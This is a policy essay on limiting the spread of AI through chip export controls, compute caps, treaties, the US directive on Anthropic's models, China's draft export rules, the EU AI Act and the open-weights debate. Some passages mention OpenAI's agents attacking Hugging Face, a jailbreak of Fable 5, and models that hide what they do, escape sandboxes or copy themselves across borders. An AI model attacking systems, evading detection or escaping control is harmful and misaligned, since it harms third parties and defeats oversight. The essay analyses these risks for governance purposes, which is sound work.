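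Smuggling has made up part of the deficit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Trade records give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is large, though such records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

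For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a much lower median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating demand. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong are comparable in scale to all the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so letting these chips in would raise China's total by more than a fifth.

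The controls affect models much less than chips. Despite their shortage of compute, Chinese laboratories publish models that are only about four to seven months behind in hacking. Without the controls, those models might have been closer or even ahead, but there is no way to check. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the shortage is a reason to keep the controls. CEPA's Rostoum thinks the controls give American companies "a handful of years", and Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that they add costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads.

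Critics also say that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that this concern led to the decision to allow H200 sales. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and large Chinese technology companies had already placed the orders.

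The controls very likely helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. But Beijing kept favouring Chinese chips after Washington offered better ones, so lifting the controls now might not do much to slow China's development of its own chips. It would certainly give Chinese developers more compute in the meantime, if Beijing let the chips in. For the next few years, I expect the shortage of compute to matter more than the boost the controls give Chinese chipmakers. But if China ends up with a complete supply chain of its own, other governments will have lost their best means of limiting compute there.

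A more basic problem is that Washington designed these controls to stay ahead of a rival rather than to slow proliferation. They barely affect how many American or allied companies can train a frontier model. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

A government could instead forbid anyone to train a model with more than a certain number of operations. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of f each year, a cap that starts at K0 has to fall to

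K(t) = K0 / f^t

after t years to keep the same capability out of reach. Only better algorithms count towards f here. Cheaper chips don't change how many operations a run takes, although they do let more people afford it.

The table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP and uses two rates, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of f = 6 and a much slower f = 2. The last column gives the number of H100s that could use up the f = 6 allowance in a year, running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

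| Years | Cap needed if f = 2 | Cap needed if f = 6 | H100s needed for a year, if f = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 |

If training became six times more efficient each year (f = 6) and the government left the cap at 10^26 operations, then after two years a run just under the cap would be as good as a run of 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start.

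Since nobody knows f in advance, regulators would have to guess how fast to lower the cap. If they waited for tests to show that smaller runs had reached the forbidden capability, somebody would already have the model and might have published it. A cap on training also does nothing about weights that people already have. People can improve those models with further training that uses relatively little compute, or get more from them by letting them reason for longer.

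But a cap might also slow the progress that undermines it, because researchers who can't do large runs may find fewer of the big advances. No one knows how much this would reduce f.

### What happens to ordinary computing?

At 10^26 FLOP, a cap affects almost nobody except a few rich companies. If f is 6, after three years it affects anyone with about 37 H100s, which includes many universities and medium-sized businesses. After five years, a single H100 or five of the best gaming cards could exceed it by running for a year.

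Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. A cap that falls with algorithmic progress eventually conflicts with this advice. The authorities would then have to inspect small laboratories and perhaps homes, or accept that they could no longer contain the capability. At f = 6, a cap seems unlikely to last much more than three years before they face that choice. At f = 2, the cap would take nearly eight years to fall to the same 37 chips.

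Counting operations would not be enough either. Some weather services' supercomputers do 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 in under twelve days. An inspector would need to examine the work itself, or a record of it that the owner can't fake, to tell whether the machine was forecasting rain or training a model. Companies and hospitals have good reasons to keep their work private. Methods that reveal only the kind of calculation would help, but they would have to work even when the owner is trying to cheat.

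### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Governments have kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine partly by controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Chips resemble these materials in several ways, but model weights hardly resemble them at all.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Needs a reactor or enrichment plant | Needs advanced factories and tools | Costly to train, almost free to copy |
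| Counting | By weight | By serial number | Impossible once copies are out |
| Signs of a hidden supply | Radiation, traces of dust | Power use and heat, if there are many | None |
| Amount that matters | Several kilograms | Falls as algorithms improve | One copy |
| Use from another country | No | Yes, by renting | Yes, by sending the file |
| After use | Consumed in the explosion | Ready for the next training run | Unchanged |

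The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes. States declare their material and facilities, and inspectors verify the amounts, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. The agency assumes that a state might make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, and tries to detect a diversion of that size before the state has time to make one.

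Much of this would work for chips. Manufacturers could report every chip they sold, and inspectors could compare serial numbers with a register, put seals on servers and visit unannounced. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a country can't start making advanced chips in a small workshop.

However, the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium depends on physics, and chips have no equivalent. Two hundred diverted chips might be harmless one year and enough for a dangerous training run two years later. People abroad can also use chips over a network, which isn't possible with plutonium. And millions of companies want AI chips for ordinary work, whereas very few have any use for plutonium.

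An AGI's weights are more like the design of a bomb than its material. An inspector can confirm that a company has a file, but not that nobody else does. Nuclear designs are less dangerous because a bomb-maker still needs fissile material. Someone with an AGI's weights would still need hardware to run them, but a server is much easier to get than a few kilograms of plutonium. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls on chip production and large training runs, but it gives little reason to hope that a model can be recovered after it has spread.

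### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states limit proliferation by tracking high-end chips, guarding model weights and requiring safeguards on AI systems, much as they try to keep weapons material from terrorists. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

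"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence between great powers. If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that the threat of it already discourages such attempts. States would verify each other's behaviour mostly by spying, and would enforce restraint through sabotage.

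Deterrence requires a rival to know when a project has become dangerous. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but progress in AI may come from a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. A government might start a war over an ordinary product if it attacked too early, or be too late if it waited. Deterrence also works only against holders with facilities to bomb. It can't do much about a thousand companies with a few servers each, so the plan depends on its nonproliferation half succeeding.

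Wang has since sounded less confident. In a November 2026 essay, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a vastly superior superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

### A treaty with thresholds

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to develop it safely. The United States and China would lead it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent in one cluster would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility.

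Inspectors would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how they were used, with help from national intelligence services and whistleblowers. Members could respond to violations with trade restrictions and other measures, including force as a last resort.

Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. With algorithmic progress at f = 6, MIRI's 10^24 cap would have to fall below that within a year to hold capability constant, so a cluster too small to require registration could exceed the lowered cap. To address this, MIRI also proposes restricting research into better training methods and letting a technical body revise the thresholds.

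Many people would also find that part the hardest to accept, because governments would have to forbid certain kinds of computer science, and research is far easier to hide than a data centre. MIRI itself says that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Even if it did, people could keep running models that were already public. The draft is meant to prevent the first AGI, and would be much less useful after one had escaped.

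### Pacing by agreement among companies

Amodei made a milder proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

Evaluators inside a company could check whether it was keeping its promises far better than outsiders reading its press releases. But there is no penalty for breaking such a promise, and a company that thought it was falling behind could withdraw. The promise also doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it. If the leaders slow down for a year and their followers remain only four to seven months behind the frontier, the followers could catch up, and some of them publish their weights. A pause would then protect people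 only if the leaders used the time for something that also helped against systems built by others.

In September 2026 a British MP introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. A national ban could have inspectors and penalties, but on its own it would not restrict developers abroad.

### The US–China dialogue

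Only one of these international efforts includes both the United States and China, and it is the least demanding. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel through which each side could warn the other of serious incidents. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

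Neither the United States nor China accepted a limit on training or chips, so there is no limit to verify or enforce. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls out of the preparatory talks. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but they did not include this in any written statement.

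A warning channel could still be useful if a system escaped and began to copy itself across borders, because each government would want to know quickly that the other had not launched an attack. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would count. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was also no public word by mid-November on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Governments also can't warn each other about incidents they don't know about, and OpenAI took 11 days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

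The dialogue might grow into something stronger, as arms control talks sometimes have, but the American government currently says it doesn't want that. Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot of distillation, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

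## Can governments control who receives a model?

Limits on chips do little to control models that are already trained, so governments have begun to regulate models as well. In 2026 the United States briefly barred foreigners from two American models, and China proposed requiring its developers to get a licence before exporting their strongest models.

To reduce the risk from a widely held AGI, a rule on who may receive a model has to take effect before the weights are public, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It also has to bind foreign developers, or people will get the same capability from another country. Ideally it would affect what holders connect the model to as well.

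### Weights and access

A developer can serve a foreign customer by giving them the model's weights, or by running the model on its own servers and sending back the answers. Traditional export controls assume that a controlled item moves from one country to another. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that with a hosted model, the weights stay in the developer's country and only access to the capability crosses the border.

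When a government licenses an export of weights, it approves a new holder, and it can't undo this once the customer has a copy. If it licenses only access, the developer can still cut the customer off.

Published weights usually fall outside export law. American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain freely, such as the contents of a textbook, and China's draft has a similar exemption. Reddie adds the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's worldwide distribution after its developer has published it.

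Under this exemption, a company may need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. The exemption makes sense for a file that is already public, since a ban would inconvenience only law-abiding users. But the most important decision about an AGI is whether to publish its weights, and an export law with this exemption may not cover that decision.

### The American rule of January 2025

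In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute. According to ChinaTalk (2026), this figure came from a 2023 executive order, and California's AI safety law also uses it.

According to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Reddie describes its licence requirement as "currently not enforced", so on either account the rule does not restrict anyone at present.

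The rule would have done little about proliferation even if it had survived. Leading American developers rarely give their best weights to foreign customers, and thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. The rule also didn't cover open-weight models, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Its main use would have been to make American companies ask permission before putting copies of closed models in data centres abroad, where more people might be able to steal them.

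### The Fable and Mythos directive

The next American attempt was much more drastic. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

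The letter gave no details of the security concern. Reddie reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. The officials feared that attackers could use Fable 5 to hack into computers. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. If so, blocking two models could have removed only part of the danger.

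Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the company couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. An Internet address suggests which country someone is in but not their nationality, and one business account may serve employees from several countries. Reddie adds that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it made the disruption caused by the order obvious to American customers.

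The ban on foreign employees could have hurt the company just as much. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Some of them will have become citizens, but the order would still have kept many engineers from working on their own company's models.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, eased the restrictions by allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", including major American companies and government agencies, and to their foreign employees. He also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted its ban on Fable 5 too. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the administration had meanwhile extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

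The episode is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn worldwide almost at once. This ability would be very useful if a closed AGI turned out to be dangerous while all its weights were still in the developer's data centres.

But the directive restricted access by nationality, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. As written, it excluded a British hospital's security team and would have let an American criminal keep using the model.

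The directive also had no effect on models from other countries. On 13 June, the day after the directive, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which could do many of the same kinds of hacking tasks as closed models a few months older. Z.ai advertised it as a model that any company anywhere could download and run. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this release, and two others from Brazil and Japan, as responses to the directive. But Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so at most the timing and advertising were a response.

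They also argue that foreign customers learned from the ban not to depend on American models. That is plausible, since any customer could see that access can end in an evening. Their figures don't show how large the effect was. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The rise began well before the ban, and much of it probably came from price and quality.

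### Is access an export?

The directive depended on a disputed reading of the law. Under the American doctrine of "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show a restricted design to a foreign colleague. If using a model resembles receiving technical knowledge, the doctrine could also apply when a foreigner in the country types a question into it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned deemed exports.

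National security officials have a reasonable argument for this view. A foreign spy who uses Mythos 5 to develop a working attack has gained something valuable, regardless of where the model's weights are stored.

The argument against it is that the customer gets the answers, not the technology that produced them. Many developers therefore say the rules should focus on users and their access rather than on the company that hosts the model. The Commerce Department took a similar view of rented computing power until November 2026.

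Reddie considers the question unsettled. The department eased its restrictions within weeks, so a court had little time to decide it. Because of this uncertainty, a developer that disagreed with an order in an emergency might keep supplying its AGI while lawyers argued. Congress could settle the question by explicitly giving the government power over hosted models.

### A voluntary review that may not feel voluntary

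Ten days before the directive, President Trump had taken a gentler approach by signing Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review in which the government can spend 30 days checking a model for cybersecurity risks before release. The order states that it is not intended to license models. It called for a detailed framework by 1 August.

By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

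A voluntary review can work much like a licence if refusing it is risky. After June, every American developer knew that the Commerce Department might block a model with a single letter, so few would want to refuse a request to review one before release. But as long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are testing for the ability to escape and self-replicate, or what happens when a model fails.

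A review before release could catch a dangerous open-weight model while its developer still had the only copy, if that developer were American and took part. Z.ai and Moonshot, which are Chinese, have no obvious reason to submit their models to the US government.

Amodei went further in an essay that June, endorsing compulsory tests, like those for new medicines, and government power to block unsafe releases. Such a law would bind American companies that would rather skip a voluntary review, including those that publish weights. Like voluntary review, it would not solve the problem of foreign developers.

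### China's draft controls

Chinese laboratories publish most of the leading open-weight models, so China's rules affect what people can download more than US rules do. Until October 2026, the Chinese government let them publish. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government could have stopped them, so officials must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

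He suggests several reasons. Open models spread Chinese technology around the world, earn goodwill, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. Chinese officials may also expect any new danger to appear first in an American model, which would give them about six months to block a Chinese equivalent. This plan works only if the danger becomes obvious in time, which it might not if the model misbehaves rarely or hides what it is doing.

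On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, it would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

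One proposed ban addresses a concern similar to the one about AGI. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes it as covering AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. These are some of the main abilities that would make a system hard to recall.

The ban may be narrower than it sounds. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it applies to technologies that meet specified thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that it may matter whether a system is wholly or mainly for such uses. If the ban covers only purpose-built attack tools, Z.ai could keep publishing general models that are good at hacking. But if it covers any model capable of such attacks,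 it would forbid the release of an open-weight AGI, which would almost certainly be capable of them.

A separate entry requires a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a frontier model. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three criteria:

- **Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP.** ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October. The largest training runs used about a fifth as much.
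- **At least two trillion weights.** Four Chinese models had crossed this line, including Kimi K3.
- **A place in the global top ten.** The ranking can be for performance, safety, training efficiency or even the number of requests a model receives, and the draft names no official ranking.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links the size criterion to models trained on sensitive "important data", but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe a separate entry for such data.

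Neither number measures danger well. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, and it has only 700 billion weights. ChinaTalk notes that developers could design models to stay just under two trillion. Colville says GPT-6 Astra took about 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, another developer could match Astra a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what the largest Chinese training runs have already used. A Chinese model as capable as Astra could therefore be well below the compute threshold.

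The top-ten criterion would probably cover such a model, and it doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. But it depends on the model's rank at the time of export, so a model could fall out of the top ten when better ones appear, without becoming less dangerous.

### How the draft treats different ways of exporting a model

In June the United States had treated access to a hosted model as an export. China's commerce ministry took the opposite view in answers to journalists, reported in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The same model can therefore face different rules in the two countries.

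| How people abroad get a restricted model | What they receive | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | Answers | No licence |
| Through the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Answers, from weights now outside China | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| As weights for their own servers | The model | An export that needs a licence |
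| As a lightweight version on a phone or laptop | A reduced model | No licence, though "lightweight" has no detailed definition |
| As published weights | The model, for everyone | An automatic licence to publish; no controls once public |

The draft is therefore strictest when a company gives weights to one identified customer, and more lenient when it gives them to everybody. This is the wrong way round for limiting proliferation. It makes more sense as a way to stop Chinese technology from being sold off while keeping the benefits of openness, and ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property.

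How much the draft would slow publication depends on what "automatic" means. The ministry says exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. Colville points out that China has never had automatic licences for technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects open releases to continue much as before, with the government mainly monitoring them, but notes that officials could later use the system to delay or block one. The system would be a change because the government would hear about a dangerous model before it was public and would have a legal procedure for stopping it.

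Part of the system has been operating since 16 October. Companies must now register before they export any listed technology, and they must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing. State media have an interest in making the process look easy, but Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so registration evidently didn't stop leading models from being released.

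The comment period ended on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. Meanwhile, ChinaTalk notes, developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public would be exempt.

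### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that put a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of tasks) on the European market, wherever those companies are based. On paper, it binds American and Chinese developers as well as European ones, but it is not an export law.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against intruders and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

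The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses systemic risk. The EU therefore treats powerful open-weight models much like powerful closed ones, whereas export laws tend to exempt the open-weight ones.

The compute threshold has the same weakness as China's, though it is ten times lower. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, probably falls just below the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it has to notice the model and act.

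A developer has duties before release but doesn't need the European Commission's approval to release a model. A recall order after release could work for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one. The threat of a fine might still make a developer more careful before publishing. That threat works best on companies with European customers and offices, and has hardly any effect on a laboratory that publishes its weights in another country and earns nothing in Europe.

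### Release to vetted users first

Developers can restrict who receives a model without waiting for a government. Webster describes how Anthropic first offered Mythos to organisations it trusted, so that they could use it to strengthen their defences, and then developed a weaker version for the public. OpenAI has likewise reserved the most dangerous abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small vetted group.

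This gives defenders a head start. For Mythos Preview, it lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly companies fix the flaws the model finds.

Staged release also keeps the weights with the developer. But people outside the vetted organisations may still gain access to the model, as they did with Mythos Preview. Reddie warns that such arrangements let companies decide who receives strategically important technology, although their commercial interests may differ from the public interest.

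A developer of open-weight models can do something similar by selling access for a while before it publishes the weights, but it has to find any serious problem in that time.

A company that keeps its best model closed can later change its mind, and its rivals don't have to follow its example. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, which Webster thinks was most likely a business decision. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing its top models and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

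### Who decides what the model connects to?

The table compares the measures that are in use or still under discussion.

| Measure | Does it act before weights are public? | Does it bind foreign developers? | Does it affect what holders connect the model to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American directive of June 2026 | It covered closed models only | No | No |
| American review under Order 14409 | Yes, if the developer takes part | No | Unclear, as the framework is unpublished |
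| China's draft | Yes, but licences to publish may be automatic | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but developers need no approval | Yes, if they supply Europe | Hardly |
| Staged release | Yes, while the developer chooses to wait | No | It limits customers, not other holders |

Export controls mainly govern who receives a technology. A government could license a model on condition that the recipient keeps it offline, and refuse further licences if the recipient breaks that condition. But this doesn't work when a developer publishes the weights, because there is no named recipient to whom the condition can apply.

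Some domestic rules come closer. China requires a security assessment before a company offers an AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. But a company that connects an agent to the Internet for its own use isn't offering a public service. The EU has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, but they depend on a system's purpose, and an agent with a harmless purpose can still have unrestricted access.

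Once a model is published, governments have the most influence over the companies that host it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are an obvious one, because most people who use the largest open-weight models depend on them, and some are American. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud. The American government could require Amazon to identify customers who run large numbers of agents and to stop any agents that attack other computers, whether the model is American or Chinese.

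Such a rule would cover foreign models without their developers' cooperation, and it would apply at the point where the agents go online. It would miss anyone who uses a host in a less strict country or owns a suitable server, and it would miss more people each year as smaller models caught up with larger ones.

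## Is it better to slow the spread or to prepare for it?

In July 2026, as Moonshot prepared to publish the weights of Kimi K3, American officials considered acting against open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that one option was sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Within days, more than 200 companies had signed an open letter defending open weights, and Dario Amodei had explained why Anthropic would not sign it. Some researchers think this debate focuses too much on who gets the models and not enough on preparing for when everyone has them.

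### The case for restriction

People who favour restriction usually start from the fact that publishing weights is irreversible. In a statement Anthropic posted on 27 July, Amodei wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". A developer that waits can still publish later.

An attacker also needs to succeed only once, so even very reliable defences are likely to fail eventually if enough people try.

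Both reasons become stronger if the model is an AGI. The guest essay in AI Frontiers calls releasing one "a terrible mistake, one of the most irresponsible actions in history". People usually make a new technology safer by learning from accidents, but they might not get a second chance with a system that hides, copies itself and improves. According to the essay, release also might not help defenders much, because the United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists. Criminals and hostile states would gain far more from an expert in every subject. This argument is less convincing for computer security, because most hospitals and town councils have no security experts.

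The essay also describes a slower danger, that AGIs might take over more and more jobs and decisions until no human institution could reverse the change. Keeping the weights secret would not prevent this, because companies could become just as dependent on an AGI they rent from a closed developer.

The essay's remedy is for nobody to build an AGI until people can definitely control it. Amodei's proposals are milder. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because terrorists are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses a ban would affect. He wants to keep powerful chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He has also endorsed giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, so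 an open-weight model that failed its tests might never be released.

Amodei admits that the tests would have to be worldwide to work. He thinks even China might agree to some of them, because biological weapons threaten it too. His main fear, which doesn't concern open weights, is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, and use it for conquest or repression.

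### The case for openness

Microsoft organised the companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are dangerous too, especially if only a few companies have them.

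If a handful of companies own all the best models, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules, and one breach or bad decision can affect millions of people. The letter calls such companies "single points of failure". For example, a single government order, the American directive of June 2026, led Anthropic to cut off all its Fable 5 customers. If they had been using a downloaded model, nobody could have taken it away from them.

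With AGI, this concentration of power could become extreme. A government or company with the only AGI would have the equivalent of a huge skilled workforce that never refused an order. Publishing the weights would end the monopoly, but power would still be unequal. If an AGI cost as much to run as Kimi K3, about $35,000 a month for each copy, a large state could run many thousands of copies and a small charity perhaps one.

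Competition between several closed developers can also limit concentration, as can laws that guarantee customers access. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in August that people face a false choice between regulating AI and distributing it widely. He may be right, but any system of licences would also need protection against abuse by the government that issues them.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face reportedly defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to capable enough frontier ones. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* attributes this account to an executive at another company, Neo4j. A developer of closed models could have given Hugging Face special access, but only if someone had known in advance that Hugging Face would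 need it.

Another argument for publishing a model's weights is that outsiders can find its faults only if they can examine it. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which many programmers inspect and repair. Hindustan Times objects that published weights usually come without the training data or the exact training method, so the model remains a black box. A developer that wants outside scrutiny can share its weights privately with a few trusted laboratories, but the developer then chooses who examines the model.

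Finally, if one country holds back, people can use another country's models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models or it will cede the field to China. In the latest week measured as of 3 December, Chinese laboratories' models processed 73 per cent of the text on OpenRouter and American ones processed 19 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, and American models had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter.

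A good American open-weight model would give hospitals and banks a safer choice, but it would do little to stop criminals, who can choose whichever model has the abilities they want and the weakest safeguards. If an American company published a model that was better at hacking than anything already available, the model would add to the danger however responsible the company was.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services, and an analyst cited by UA.News says open models may bring customers to both.

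### The case for using the delay

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, rejects this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, though she accepts that "even a single attack could be catastrophic".

Toner's main reason is that any fixed capability gets cheaper over time, so a government would have to watch more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land.

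She calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Power companies can improve their security, for example, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from an attack.

The buffer gets longer if developers publish a little later or if researchers predict dangerous abilities earlier. If researchers predict an ability three months before it appears at the frontier, and an open-weight model matches it five months after it appears, defenders have eight months to prepare. Toner therefore supports some restrictions, as long as their purpose is to gain time.

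*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. The paper argues that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also prevents beneficial uses.

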